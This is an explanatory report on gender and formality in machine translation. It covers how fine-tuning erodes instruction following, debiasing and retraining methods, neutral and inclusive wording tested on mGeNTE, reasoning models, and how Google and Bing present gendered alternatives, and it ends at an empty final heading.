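Developers often improve a general language model's translation by *fine-tuning* it, or training it further, on parallel text. In *Fine-Tuning LLMs for Translation*, Scholz, Thulke and colleagues (2026) tested whether the fine-tuned model can still follow instructions about the translation. They trained Llama 3.1 8B on a million Spanish-English examples. Its score on COMET, the learned quality measure, rose from 86 to 87, but its ability to follow instructions fell sharply.

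Before the training, a request for a formal Spanish version of "I am with you there, what is your favorite movie?" produced the polite "usted". Afterwards, the same request produced the familiar "contigo" and "tu". Across the test, the share of translations with the requested formality fell from 87% to 56%, where chance is 50%. The model also followed requests for a shorter translation only 21% of the time, down from 80%.

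The researchers compared eleven ways to stop a model forgetting its other skills. *Elastic weight consolidation* preserved general abilities best. It penalises changes to the parameters that those abilities depend on:

total loss = translation loss + λ × Σ Fᵢ (θᵢ − θᵢ⁰)².

θᵢ is a parameter's current value, θᵢ⁰ is its value before fine-tuning, Fᵢ estimates how important the parameter is to the abilities worth keeping, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The main alternative was to mix examples of the instructions into the training text. The general score in the table averages eight tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics, coding and instruction following.

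| Training | General score | Formality followed | Gender followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (the original model) | 67 | 87% | 52% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 56 | 56% | 18% |
| With elastic weight consolidation | 65 | 56% | 18% |
| With 800 examples, worded like the test | 62 | 96% | 78% |
| With 800 examples, worded differently | 62 | 54% | 18% |

The last two rows combine results from separate models, one trained on formality examples and one on gender examples. Each model kept only the skill it was trained on, and only when the test requests were worded like those in training. A model trained on "Use the formal form of address" didn't respond to a request for "a formal tone". This supports Cohere's decision to vary the wording of its training prompts, but Scholz and colleagues didn't test whether more varied wording would solve the problem.

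The researchers suggest that elastic weight consolidation fails here because following an instruction about a translation is part of translating. Fine-tuning hardly needs to change the parameters used for mathematics, so a penalty can protect them, but fine-tuning keeps pushing on the parameters used for translation, including those that handle formality. The researchers didn't measure how far individual parameters moved, so this remains a hypothesis.

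The gender test was unusually hard because it asked for the opposite of the gender in the English, and even the original model managed this only half the time. A fine-tuned model might still follow an instruction that supplies information the English leaves out. But performance also fell almost to chance on the formality test, which is closer to an ordinary request. Scholz and colleagues tested short commands on fairly small models, so it is unknown whether larger models also lose the ability to use a longer brief. A developer who checked only translation quality would miss the decline in instruction-following, because quality went up.

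### Who can write the brief?

A brief helps only if someone knows that a choice exists and which option is right. Professional translators know what to ask their clients. Carpuat and colleagues cite an estimate that 99.97% of people who use machine translation aren't professional translators, and they warn that many of them may not realise why a brief matters.

Users who describe the situation need to know less about the target language to get the right level of politeness. Someone who writes "this is an email to my daughter's teacher" needn't know that German has formal and informal words for "you". Describing the situation helps less with gender, because a person who doesn't know that German distinguishes "Arzt" from "Ärztin" has little reason to mention that the doctor is a woman, and nothing else about the situation reveals it.

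Software can sometimes supply the missing fact without the user's help. A messaging app may have a record of who is writing to whom, and Moryossef and colleagues suggested taking their added phrases from such data. But a patient who writes "I will see the doctor tomorrow" may never have met the doctor. In that case, neither the patient nor the app can supply the doctor's gender for the brief.

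## Can retraining remove the default?

Retraining can make a translation system much better at using a cue such as "she". When the text contains no cue, retraining can only change which reading the system produces, or how often it produces each one. This difference is easy to miss because most studies measure success on WinoMT, where a pronoun nearly always shows the correct gender.

Researchers have tried four main approaches: altering how a model represents words, adding training sentences with the genders swapped, training briefly on a small balanced set, and choosing differently among translations the model can already produce. Most of the results date from 2019 to 2023 and come from dedicated translation systems, so they are weak evidence of how well today's language models perform.

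### Altering how a model represents words

A word's embedding, the list of numbers that represents it in a model, depends on the contexts in which the word appears. "Doctor" often appears near "he", so its embedding can carry a trace of the masculine. *Hard debiasing* finds the direction that separates pairs such as "he" and "she", then removes that component from words that should be neutral. If v is a word's embedding and g is the gender direction (with a length of 1), the new embedding is

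v′ = v − (v · g) g.

The hope is that the model will then take the doctor's gender from the pronoun.

*Equalizing Gender Bias in Neural Machine Translation with Word Embeddings Techniques* (Escudé Font and Costa-jussà, 2019) tested this on translation from English into Spanish. The test sentences followed the pattern "I've known her for a long time, my friend works as an accounting clerk", in which "friend" should be translated as "amiga" (feminine). Some used "Mary" instead of "her". The table shows how often the system wrote "amiga".

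| Embeddings | With "her" | With "Mary" |
|---|---|---|
| Learned along with the translation model | 99.8% | 69.5% |
| Trained beforehand, in encoder and decoder | 100% | 90% |
| Trained beforehand and debiased, in both | 99.9% | 100% |
| Debiased, in the encoder only | 100% | 99.5% |
| Debiased, in the decoder only | 12% | 0% |

Debiasing the embeddings in both the encoder and decoder raised the "Mary" score by 30 points, but pre-training the embeddings without debiasing accounted for about 20 of those. Debiasing only the decoder almost eliminated feminine translations. Even with both debiased, the improvement didn't always extend to the rest of the sentence. When the friend was a refrigeration mechanic, the system wrote the feminine "amiga" but kept the masculine "mecánico".

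*Applying Intrinsic Debiasing on Downstream Tasks* (2024) used a harder test, the 1,584 WinoMT sentences that go against a stereotype. The best combination of method and placement raised accuracy only from 57.7% to 61.9% in German, from 45.6% to 48.4% in Hebrew and from 41.0% to 41.2% in Russian. One likely reason is that translation models split many words into pieces. Debiasing worked best on job titles that the model doesn't split, which make up 83% of those in German but 59% in Russian. Debiasing every piece in the vocabulary produced garbled translations.

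### Swapping the genders in training sentences

Another approach is to add a sentence about a woman for every training sentence about a man, and vice versa. This is fairly easy in English, where often only a pronoun changes, but in French every word that agrees in gender may have to change too.

In *Reducing Gender Bias in Neural Machine Translation as a Domain Adaptation Problem*, Saunders and Byrne (2020) swapped words such as "he" and "she" in English sentences, had their existing model translate the new sentences, and trained it further on the results. WinoMT accuracy rose from 60% to 63% in German and from 50% to 54% in Spanish, but fell from 51% to 48% in Hebrew. The new translations came from a model with the bias they were trying to remove, which probably limited the gain.

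In *Reducing Gender Bias in Machine Translation through Counterfactual Data Generation*, Naik, Rarrick and Chowdhary (2023) edited the existing translations instead. They picked short sentences with one gendered pronoun and one job title. They swapped the English pronoun, then used a program to change the job title in the translation and the words that agree with it. Because they also kept the original sentences, each job appeared equally often with each gender, in identical contexts.

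Retraining on about 1,000 sentence pairs in French and Italian, and 400 in Spanish, raised WinoMT accuracy from 56% to 77% in Spanish, from 54% to 71% in French and from 41% to 57% in Italian, with almost no loss in BLEU.

The program also introduced errors. One original sentence was "If the client does not like the photograph, he pays nothing." The swapped English had "she", and the French had "la cliente", but the later French pronoun was still "il" ("he"). After training on such pairs, the French model often translated "she" as "il", which the original model hadn't done. The model's WinoMT score rose anyway, because WinoMT checks only the job title.

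### Training on 388 balanced sentences

Saunders and Byrne had more success with a tiny set of sentences written for the purpose. They put 194 job titles into two templates, "The [job] finished his work" and "The [job] finished her work", to make 388 sentences. They translated these by machine and checked the results by hand. Then they trained an existing translation model on the sentences and their translations for a few minutes. The two versions of each sentence differ only in gender, so the model can predict the right noun in the translation only by using the pronoun.

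Retraining risks *catastrophic forgetting*, in which a model loses earlier abilities when it trains on new material. The risk is high here because the new material consists of 388 nearly identical sentences. One of the two ways Saunders and Byrne limited the damage was elastic weight consolidation, which penalizes changes to important parameters. Scholz and colleagues later tested this method on language models.

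The other was *lattice rescoring*, which uses both the original model and the retrained one. The original model translates the sentence, and a program lists every version of that translation with different gender forms, such as "der Arzt" and "die Ärztin". The retrained model then chooses among them. Because the retrained model can't change anything else, whatever it lost in retraining does little harm.

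Each cell in the table gives BLEU on ordinary text, followed by WinoMT accuracy.

| Version | German | Spanish | Hebrew |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 42.7 / 60% | 27.8 / 50% | 23.8 / 51% |
| Balanced set, stopped early | 40.8 / 78% | 26.7 / 69% | 22.9 / 66% |
| Balanced set, full training | 36.5 / 85% | 25.3 / 72% | 22.5 / 73% |
| Balanced set with the penalty | 42.2 / 74% | 27.2 / 68% | 23.3 / 65% |
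| Original, rescored by the fully trained model | 42.5 / 82% | 27.7 / 68% | 23.6 / 64% |

Full training lowered the BLEU score by six points in German, while rescoring kept most of the gain in accuracy and lost almost no quality. Rescoring kept less of the gain in Hebrew, where the original model was weak. It can correct a word's gender only if the original translation contains some form of the right word.

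When Saunders and Byrne removed every job that appears in WinoMT from the balanced set, accuracy still reached 71% in German, so the model hadn't simply memorised the job titles. Rescoring needs only the finished text, so it also works on other companies' translations. It raised Google Translate's German accuracy from 59% to 80% and SYSTRAN's from 49% to 78%.

Naik and colleagues later found a simpler way to limit forgetting by mixing in a few hundred random sentences from the original training text. On one French test, this cut the loss in BLEU from 1.2 points to 0.6, but gender accuracy fell from 78% to 72%.

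### Choosing among existing candidates

Reranking leaves the model unchanged and picks a different translation from its list of candidates. In the 2021 experiment described earlier, Saunders and colleagues raised German accuracy from 60% to 84% this way, but they used the test's answer key to identify the person each pronoun referred to. When they used a language model to identify the person instead, accuracy was still 82% in German, and it rose from 48% to 64% in Spanish and from 48% to 63% in Hebrew.

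The method can also select new gender-neutral forms. For each of 1,826 sentences with "they", the researchers added one German translation with a placeholder for a neutral ending to the list of candidates. Reranking chose that translation 92% of the time. A real system would first have to be able to produce such forms.

When candidates match the cue equally well, reranking chooses the most probable one, so without a cue the default wins again.

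### The other person in the sentence

WinoMT sentences mention two people, but the score covers only one. In "The developer argued with the designer because she did not like the design", "she" refers to the developer, and nothing indicates the designer's gender.

In their 2020 study of gender tags, Saunders and colleagues found that training on the balanced set also affected the second person mentioned in a sentence. The share of translations in which that person's gender matched the pronoun rose by 27 percentage points in German and 30 in Spanish. Naik and colleagues found the same pattern in all three of their languages. Their original French model translated both people in "The hairdresser shouted at the driver because she crashed the car" as men, while the retrained models translated both as women.

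Much of the gain in accuracy may therefore come from a crude rule that makes everyone in a sentence feminine if the sentence contains "she". This rule gives the right answer for the driver, but it replaces one unjustified assumption about the hairdresser with another.

Saunders and colleagues then trained models on sentences about two people of different genders, with a gender tag after each job title. With the correct tag, one model reached 77% accuracy in German and 81% in Spanish, and the second person's gender in the translation hardly changed. Without tags, it did slightly worse than the original model, so it had learned to follow the tags but not to work out whom "she" refers to.

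### What training cannot supply

Suppose a man and a woman both enter "I am a doctor". The system receives the same text from both, so no amount of training can enable it to tell them apart. If a share *p* of such users are women, and the system writes the feminine with probability *q*, then the expected share who get the right word is

pq + (1 − p)(1 − q).

Retraining can change *q*, how often the system chooses the feminine form. But unless the system gets more information, the share of users who receive the correct form cannot exceed the larger of *p*, the proportion of users who are women, and 1 − *p*. When half of the users are women, that share is 50% whatever *q* is.

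Saunders and Byrne acknowledge this limit. They note that "The doctor had been busy" can't be resolved without further context, and they restrict their method to sentences that indicate the person's gender. When a sentence lacks that information, retraining can replace one default with another, as in the debiased Ukrainian model described earlier, which turned an always-male mechanic into an always-female one.

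One reply is that a more varied default would still be better for users as a group, because it would spread the errors across men and women instead of putting them all on women. Readers may benefit too. The 2025 review by Savoldi and colleagues cites research suggesting that masculine job titles can reinforce stereotypes and affect how well women do in those jobs. This harm comes from the overall pattern, so a more varied default could reduce it even if no single translation became more reliable.

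However, varying the gender produces more errors overall than a masculine default when most people in a job are men. A system that translates each sentence separately might also make the same doctor a man in one sentence and a woman in the next. In German, the two possible errors aren't quite equivalent, because "Arzt" can refer to a doctor of any gender, while "Ärztin" always means a woman.

The reply is therefore a good reason to make defaults less stereotyped, but it doesn't solve the individual user's problem. A woman who is called "Arzt" in her letter isn't helped by the use of "Ärztin" in someone else's, and neither of them learns that the system guessed.

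### Training language models since 2025

A model can also learn to treat a missing cue as a separate case. Zahraei and Emami (2025), in *Translate With Care*, studied translation into English from Turkish, Persian and four other languages whose pronouns don't mark gender. Each test item mentions a man and a woman and then uses a pronoun for one of them, as in "Sally and Adam are rivals. He/she runs faster." The context makes clear which person is meant in only some of the items.

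They trained mBART-50, an older translation model, on a few thousand such examples, with "one" as the correct pronoun when the context left gender open. In open cases where a stereotype might influence the choice, the original model used a neutral pronoun (as in "One runs faster") 0.7% of the time, and the retrained model did so 93% of the time. When the context did settle the gender, the retrained model was nearly as accurate as GPT-4, so it had learned to tell the two cases apart rather than just replace every "he" with "one".

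The method has narrow uses because "one" makes sense only when the sentence mentions two people to choose between, and not when it mentions a single doctor. General translation quality also fell slightly in all six languages. GPT-4 got only 35% of the whole test right, partly because the scoring didn't accept "they" as a neutral answer.

Broader training helps less with the default. Manna and colleagues found that instruction tuning made TowerInstruct better at using pronouns, but the model still chose the masculine three times in four when there was no gender cue.

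Many developers also use *preference training*, in which a model learns from pairs of responses, one preferred and one rejected. *Intra-Fairness Dynamics* (2026) applied a common version, direct preference optimization, to gender bias in language models. *Detection, Classification, and Mitigation of Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) used the same method to train a model to rewrite biased sentences. Neither paper deals with translation, and published tests of how preference training affects translation defaults are hard to find.

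The formula gives some idea of what to expect. For each pair, the model minimises

loss = −log σ(β [log(P(preferred) ÷ P₀(preferred)) − log(P(rejected) ÷ P₀(rejected))]).

P is the probability that the model gives a response, and P₀ is that probability before this training. The function σ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. The parameter β, which *Intra-Fairness Dynamics* set to 0.1, controls how strongly the training keeps the model close to its starting point.

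Suppose a model gives "Arzt" a probability of 70% and "Ärztin" 30%. If the people judging the pairs prefer each word half of the time, the average loss is lowest when the part in square brackets is zero, so the model stays at 70/30 and keeps its old default. If they prefer "Ärztin" 60% of the time, the loss is lowest when the model gives "Ärztin" about 96%. Training usually stops well short of that point, but a slight preference could still create a new default more extreme than the old one.

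### A decade of proposed fixes

In 2014, the historian of science Londa Schiebinger described inviting Google and several language-processing experts to a workshop. After hearing about the problem of masculine defaults for about 20 minutes, they said, "We can fix that!" Savoldi and colleagues started their review of 133 papers from this promise. In February 2025, they found that Google Translate and DeepL still translated two Finnish sentences with the neutral pronoun "hän" as "He is a doctor" and "She is a nurse".

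Of the 133 papers, 51 proposed a way to reduce bias. The methods included special training, further training on selected text, debiased embeddings, and programs that rewrite finished translations. The reviewers found no method that was clearly best. Researchers had mostly tested each method on its own kind of problem and in a few languages. English-German appeared in 58 papers.

Savoldi and colleagues conclude that no single technical fix is likely to solve the problem. Missing information is only one reason. Researchers also disagree about what an unbiased system would do, users want different things, and language and social norms keep changing. The review classified papers but didn't pool their results, so it can't show how much each method helps. Gains of 20 points on WinoMT are compatible with the review's conclusion because they mostly come from sentences where everyone agrees on the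 right answer.

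## Can a translation avoid the choice by using neutral wording?

A translation can often leave a person's gender unspecified, as the source does, by referring to the person differently. Translation systems almost never do this unless the user asks. Language models do it much more often when a prompt explains how, but they still write many masculine forms, even in sentences they have just correctly labelled as needing neutral wording.

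### Existing words and new endings

The usual Italian translation of "Pensioners are in favour of strengthening criminal law" starts with "I pensionati", a masculine plural. Three professional translators who had to avoid the masculine wrote "le persone pensionate" ("pensioned people"), "chi percepisce una pensione" ("those who receive a pension") and "le persone in pensione" ("people in retirement"). "Persona" is a feminine noun, so words that agree with it are feminine too, but it can refer to a person of any gender. The example comes from mGeNTE, a test set introduced in *Mind the Inclusivity Gap* (Savoldi, Attanasio and colleagues, 2025).

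A collective noun can also replace a plural. *A Prompt Response to the Demand for Automatic Gender-Neutral Translation* (2024) gives the example "tutta la cittadinanza" ("the whole citizenry"). Sometimes a different verb is enough. "Ci siamo occupati" ("we took care of") has a masculine participle, but Piergentili (2026) notes in *Towards Gender-Inclusive Machine Translation* that the participle in "abbiamo affrontato" ("we faced") doesn't change with the speakers' gender.

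Neutral wording is easier in some languages than in others. German can turn a participle into a plural noun, as in "die Teilnehmenden" ("the participants"), and the plural article "die" doesn't vary by gender. Di Natale, Schlutter and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reasoning About Gender* that the Italian "partecipanti" doesn't vary either, but its article must be masculine "i" or feminine "le". The German singular is harder. "I am a doctor" could become "Ich bin ärztlich tätig" (roughly "I practise medicine"), which is correct but stiff.

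All of these techniques use existing words and ordinary grammar. Paired forms do too. In Polish, for example, "students" becomes "studenci i studentki", the masculine noun and the feminine noun. But paired forms mention men and women instead of leaving gender out, so they exclude people who are neither.

Other writers change the words. A German teacher can be a "Lehrer:in", with a colon between the masculine noun and the feminine ending. In Italian, an asterisk can replace the ending that shows gender, so "ragazzi" (boys) and "ragazze" (girls) both become "ragazz*". The letter schwa can also replace the ending, with "ragazzə" for one person and "ragazzɜ" for several. Savoldi and colleagues explain that the aims differ: neutral wording treats everyone alike by not mentioning gender, while new forms can make non-binary people visible.

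### Testing when neutral wording fits

A useful system has to write neutrally when the source leaves gender open and keep the gender when the source states it. mGeNTE tests both with 1,500 English sentences from the European Parliament for each of four target languages: Italian, Spanish, German and Greek. Half leave gender open, like the one about pensioners. The other half contain a gender cue, as in "I trust the Commissioner will promise that he will exercise extra vigilance."

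Most of the original translations of the open sentences used masculine generics. Women were also rare in the sentences with a gender cue, so the researchers changed the gender in some of them to make men and women equally common. They edited sentences that mentioned several people so that everyone in a sentence needed the same treatment. Of the 1,500 sentences, 987 are the same in all four languages. Each comes with a gendered human translation and a neutral one.

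Savoldi and colleagues tested five openly available language models. They gave each model a description of the task and four worked examples, two gendered and two neutral. The model had to label the English sentence "gendered" or "neutral" and then translate it accordingly. Some prompts also told the model that it was a translator specialising in gender-neutral language, and some added guidelines that recommended neutral synonyms, collective nouns and rephrasing, and ruled out masculine generics, paired forms and new endings. The four versions of the prompt included both additions, only one of them, or neither.

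GPT-4o judged the translations, labeling one neutral only if every reference to a person was neutral. On 1,000 translations that native speakers had also judged, its labels matched theirs 92% of the time, ranging from 89% in German and Greek to 96% in Spanish.

### Models recognise the need but don't always act on it

The models labelled the English well. The table compares their average F1 score for the two labels, where 1 is perfect, with how well they produced neutral translations.

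| Model | Labelling, average of four languages | Labelling, Greek | Producing neutral translations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.94 | 0.93 | second in Spanish and Italian |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.92 | 0.91 | lower |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 0.91 | 0.88 | best overall |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.88 | 0.89 | lower |
| Phi 4 14B | 0.88 | 0.83 | second in German and Greek |

The models' skill at labelling sentences didn't always match their skill at translating them neutrally. Phi 4 was the worst at labelling sentences for translation into Greek but the second best at producing neutral Greek. Llama 3.3 was the best at labelling, but without the two additions to the prompt it produced neutral translations no more often than the small models did.

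When a model labelled a sentence "gendered", its translation was nearly always gendered too. But often fewer than half of the sentences a model labelled "neutral" were translated neutrally. Only Qwen in Spanish and German, and Phi 4 in German, did clearly better.

All the models did worse in Italian and Greek than in German and Spanish. Greek translations were also worse overall, averaging 0.83 on a learned quality score, compared with 0.95 or 0.96 for the other languages. Lower overall quality can't explain the Italian results, because Italian and Spanish both scored 0.95.

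The number of words that need changing may be part of the reason. In the human translations of the open sentences, Italian averages 2.9 gendered words per sentence and German 1.8. One leftover masculine word makes the whole translation count as gendered, so a model has more chances to fail in Italian. But Spanish averages 2.6, almost as many as Italian, so something else must matter too. Savoldi and colleagues suggest that inclusive German may be more common in training text because German speakers have adopted it more widely.

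Models from the same period could do better with other prompts. Piergentili reports a test of translating 200 of the open sentences into Italian. Without instructions about gender, Amazon Translate, DeepL and GPT-4 produced about 3% neutral or partly neutral translations, mostly by accident. With three worked examples in the prompt, GPT-4 made 65% to 70% of its translations fully neutral and another 15% partly neutral. It did equally well whether or not the examples contained the kinds of words it would have to replace, so it had learned a general method rather than a list of substitutes.

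### What the label does inside the model

To find out why a correct label so often led to a gendered translation, Savoldi and colleagues measured which parts of the prompt influenced Qwen, the model that had produced the most neutral translations. For each piece of the input, they calculated

contribution = |e · ∂L/∂e|,

where e is that piece's embedding, and L is the sum of the scores the model gave to the words it wrote. The fraction measures how much L would change if e changed slightly. A large contribution therefore means that the model's output is sensitive to that part of the input.

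The description of the task influenced Qwen's choice of label more than any other part of the prompt. Words such as "he" and "her" in the English also ranked high, but the English sentence had little influence without them. The model seems to have relied on obvious gender cues and written "neutral" when it found none.

That shortcut works well on mGeNTE because the open sentences contain no gender cues. It would fail on a sentence like "The doctor told her patient to rest", where "her" indicates the doctor's gender but not the patient's. The high labelling scores therefore don't show that a model can tell whose gender is unspecified in ordinary text.

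Different parts of the prompt influenced the translation itself, mainly the guidelines and the neutral translations in the worked examples. The label "neutral" had about the same influence whether the translation turned out neutral or gendered, so the model wrote the label but hardly used it to choose its words. This fits the finding that guidelines helped, since a label only records that the translation should be neutral and guidelines show a model how to write it that way.

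The evidence covers only one model. The method measures influence on the whole translation, although only a few of its words carry gender. Producing a neutral translation can also be harder than choosing between two words as a label, because it may require a new sentence structure.

### Why neutral translations are hard to score

For 200 of the English sentences, three professional translators per language each wrote a neutral version, following the same guidelines. Their neutral wording was identical in only 9.3% of cases in German, 11% in Spanish, 13.5% in Italian and 14.9% in Greek. A metric that counts the words shared with one human translation would therefore penalize many good neutral translations. The quality estimators that Zaranis and colleagues tested don't need a human translation, but most of them scored gendered wording higher than neutral wording.

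A judge model avoids this problem because it only checks whether a translation marks gender. But a neutral translation can still be bad. In Piergentili's test, three raters nearly always agreed on whether GPT-4's translations were neutral (0.89, where 1 is perfect agreement), but agreed much less on whether the neutral wording was acceptable (0.48 on a similar scale).

One translation rendered "journalists and human rights activists" as "persone che lavorano nel giornalismo e persone attive nella difesa dei diritti umani" ("people working in journalism and people active in the defence of human rights"). Two raters disliked the repeated "persone", though one still found the translation just about acceptable. The third rater rejected it because someone can work in journalism without being a journalist. In another case, "rapporteur" was translated as "chi ha redatto la relazione" ("who wrote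 the report"), but a rapporteur presents a report and may not have written it.

With the best prompts, about four in five translations were at least partly neutral, meaning they avoided some or all of the gender marking. Raters fully accepted just over 60% of these, or roughly half of all the translations.

### Reasoning models

DeepSeek-R1, a model that reasons before it answers, did better in a recent test. Di Natale and colleagues compared it with DeepSeek-V3, which answers directly, on 272 Italian sentences based on legal and administrative texts. Each sentence contained one expression already written in some form of inclusive Italian, and the researchers prompted the models for German that would include non-binary people. They counted both neutral wording and forms such as "Lehrer:in" as correct, but not paired forms.

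| Inclusive expression in the Italian | Correct in German, V3 | Correct in German, R1 |
|---|---|---|
| Both genders in full ("il lavoratore o la lavoratrice", "the worker") | 50% | 75% |
| Noun with one form for both genders ("paziente", "patient") | 37% | 80% |
| Collective noun ("cittadinanza", "citizenry") | 80% | 84% |
| Asterisk ("lavorator*") | 70% | 90% |
| Schwa ("lavoratorə") | 43% | 83% |
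| All 272 sentences, including other types | 51% | 75% |

R1 often moved further from the Italian wording than V3 did. For a phrase naming a male or female auditor, V3 wrote out both German nouns, while R1 wrote "die revisionsführende Person" ("the person conducting the audit"). R1 also wrote fewer expressions that named only one gender or mixed incompatible forms (10%, compared with 22% for V3).

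Each type of expression had only 20 to 30 sentences, so the overall figures are more reliable than the separate rows. The figures also cover only one expression per sentence. When that expression was neutral or used an inclusive new form, the rest of the sentence did not match it about 13% or 14% of the time with either model. Reasoning therefore improved the expression but not how consistently the rest of the sentence matched it. Some of the improvement may also come from differences in the two models' training.

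The human evaluator was strict about German compounds. Both models translated "sportelli per la cittadinanza" ("service points for the public") as "Bürgerservice", an ordinary German term for a citizens' office. The evaluator marked it as masculine because it contains "Bürger" ("citizen"), although many readers wouldn't take it to refer to men.

### Can systems write the new forms?

New forms are harder for a model because they are rare in its training text and their rules are incomplete. *Enhancing Gender-Inclusive Machine Translation with Neomorphemes and Large Language Models* (2024) found no full description of how to use the Italian asterisk and schwa. For instance, existing guides didn't cover all the combined forms of prepositions and articles, so the researchers worked out the missing ones by analogy.

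Researchers tested models on Neo-GATE, a set of 841 English sentences with Italian translations. According to *GFG -- Gender-Fair Generation* (2024), each sentence has a masculine translation, a feminine one and one with placeholders in place of gendered endings. Researchers can fill the placeholders with asterisks, schwas or symbols introduced later, so they can adapt the test as usage changes.

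Piergentili gives the results for models that received only a short explanation of the task. The program first looked for the words that should contain a new form, in any gender, and then checked their endings:

overall score = share of words found × share of those with the right new ending.

With asterisks, GPT-4 used 57% of the expected words and gave 75% of those the right ending, for an overall score of 43%. With schwas, it scored 28%. The open model Mixtral scored 13% with asterisks and 8% with schwas, while Llama 2 and a version of Tower scored close to zero. GPT-4 and Mixtral also produced many new forms that were wrong or in the wrong place.

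These models are old, but R1 made related mistakes in German. It wrote "die Kandidat:in", which combines a feminine article with an inclusive noun, where "der:die Kandidat:in" would be consistent. It also translated the Italian "tutt*" ("everyone") as "All*". In Italian the asterisk replaces an ending, but in German it goes between the masculine and feminine parts of a word, so "All*" isn't a normal inclusive form.

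### Length, readability and official rules

Inclusive wording can make a text longer. In *Integrating gender inclusivity into large language models via instruction tuning* (2025), a Polish sentence about students winning an award has 7 words with a masculine generic and 12 with paired forms, because the adjective and the verb also need two versions. Neutral wording is usually shorter than paired forms, but the Italian "persone che lavorano nel giornalismo" uses five words where "giornalisti" uses one.

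Neutral wording may change little in most texts. Savoldi and colleagues cite a 2024 study of German newspapers and magazines by Carolin Müller-Spitzer and others, which found that inclusive language would affect less than 1% of the words. The share would be higher in a job advertisement or a biography, where most sentences describe a person.

Neutral wording needn't be harder to read, either. Di Natale and colleagues cite a 2014 experiment on German legal language in which readers rated neutral nouns as easier to understand than masculine generics. The neutral nouns also made them more likely to think of women. The experiment tested established German nouns, so its results may not extend to long Italian paraphrases or to words with a colon or schwa.

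Institutions disagree about which techniques to use. The European Parliament has published guidelines on gender-neutral language, and *mGeNTE* (2025), an earlier version of the paper by Savoldi and colleagues, points to United Nations guidance for Spanish. Opponents of gender-neutral language have mostly targeted new forms. In 2024 Bavaria banned colons, asterisks and similar marks inside words in its schools and public authorities. In a 2017 circular, the French government told ministries not to use "inclusive writing" in official texts, but required job notices to name both the male and the female candidate.

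The same translation can therefore be right for one client and wrong for another. The Polish guidelines in the 2025 paper call for paired forms in many sentences where the mGeNTE prompt prohibits them. A developer can't satisfy both with one default, so the system must be given the rules that apply. A brief could supply them if the model can follow it.

### When neutral wording removes information

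Neutral wording is a poor choice when the source states someone's gender for a reason. In one English sentence in mGeNTE, the speaker says that "we women" suffer the most in war zones but also offer alternatives to war. The translators had to write a neutral version for comparison. Two of the German versions say "wir" ("we") and an Italian one says "noi esseri umani" ("we human beings"), which loses the point of the sentence. Some Spanish and Greek versions kept it with phrases such as "las personas de género femenino" ("people of feminine gender"), which are longer than "women" and no more neutral.

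Removing gender can also conflict with the aims of inclusive language. *Lost in translation?* (Link, 2025) traces efforts to make women more visible in German back to the 1970s, and notes that writers who use inclusive forms often choose them deliberately. If the source says "Lehrerinnen und Lehrer" to make clear that women teach too, translating it with a collective noun would remove the explicit mention of women.

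For a non-binary person, neutral wording or a new form may be the only accurate translation. *Translating non-binary coming-out reports*, a study of news articles about people coming out as non-binary, found that the articles often referred to these people incorrectly, more so in Italian than in German. A masculine or feminine word for the person contradicts what the article reports.

Names make it harder to decide when a translation should be neutral. GPT-4o, used as a judge, was instructed to ignore them, so it would count a masculine or feminine translation of "Maria is a pensioner" as wrong without a further cue. This protects people whose names suggest the wrong gender. But most readers would take Maria for a woman, and she might wonder why the translation leaves out her gender.

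Models can overuse neutral wording simply because a prompt mentions it. *FairTranslate* (2025), an English-French test, found that models made every sentence neutral after reading an explanation of inclusive French. The prompt also needed an instruction to use the ordinary masculine or feminine form when inclusive wording wasn't called for. In the mGeNTE experiments, every prompt explained when to use neutral wording and when to use gendered wording, with examples of each, and the models consistently kept the gender that the English stated.

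## When should a system show alternatives or ask?

Where neutral wording is awkward or doesn't exist, a system can leave the choice to the user. Showing two translations works well if the user can tell which one is right. A question in the user's language is better for people who can't read the translation, and for sentences that mention several people. But questions take time, so a system should ask only when a wrong guess is likely enough or harmful enough to justify the interruption.

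### Google Translate's first design

In December 2018, Google Translate began to show both a feminine and a masculine translation for some single words from English into French, Italian, Portuguese and Spanish, and for some phrases and sentences from Turkish into English. *Providing Gender-Specific Translations in Google Translate* (Johnson, 2018) describes the three steps behind the Turkish feature.

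First, a classifier trained on thousands of human-labelled examples decided whether the Turkish left a person's gender open. A list of neutral pronouns wouldn't have been enough, because "Biliyor mu?" contains no pronoun but can mean either "Does he know?" or "Does she know?"

If the classifier found that a sentence left gender open, the system requested feminine, masculine and ordinary translations. It specified the gender with a tag at the start of the sentence, like the politeness tag described earlier. A program then checked that the feminine and masculine translations had the requested genders and were otherwise identical. If they differed in any other way, such as one using "really" and the other "actually", the user saw only the ordinary translation.

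The model produced the requested gender 99% of the time, but the full system showed both versions for only about 60% of the sentences that qualified. Johnson estimates that about 10% of Turkish queries were ambiguous, so roughly 6 queries in 100 got two translations and another 4 got a single default translation without the alternative.

### Translating first and rewriting afterwards

The main problem was that the system wrote the two translations independently, so they often differed in ways unrelated to gender. Each new source language also needed its own classifier. *A Scalable Approach to Reducing Gender Bias in Google Translate* (Johnson, 2020) describes a design that avoids both problems. The system first translates the sentence once, as usual. If a neutral source has produced a gendered translation, a second model rewrites it in the other gender, turning "He is a doctor" into "She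 is a doctor". The system then checks that only the gender has changed.

The rewriter works entirely in English, so engineers could train it on ordinary English text. They made training pairs by swapping the pronouns in millions of sentences. Because "her" becomes "him" in "I called her" but "his" in "her car", they used a language model to pick the most natural version. The rewriter produced the requested gender 99% of the time.

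Google measured the improvement as *bias reduction*, the relative fall in how often the system chose a gender that the source didn't state:

bias reduction = (old rate − new rate) ÷ old rate.

For Turkish, the first design achieved a 60% reduction and the new one achieved 95%. For Finnish, Hungarian and Persian, which Google added at the same time, the figure was at least 90%. When the system showed two translations, it was right to do so 97% of the time. These figures come from Google's own tests, in which a case counts as solved once both translations appear, so they don't show whether users then picked the right one.

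Google also added English-to-Spanish sentences in 2020, but with the older three-step method. Rewriting is harder in that direction because Spanish articles, nouns and adjectives may all have to change. *Bing's gendered translations tackle bias in translation* (2023) describes how Microsoft nevertheless used rewriting for Bing's translations from English into Spanish, French and Italian. The system first works out whom each pronoun refers to. In "The lawyer met her driver at the hotel lobby", it treats the lawyer as a woman and offers alternatives only for the driver. It then builds several rewritten versions and uses the translation model to choose the most probable one.

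### What Google Translate does now

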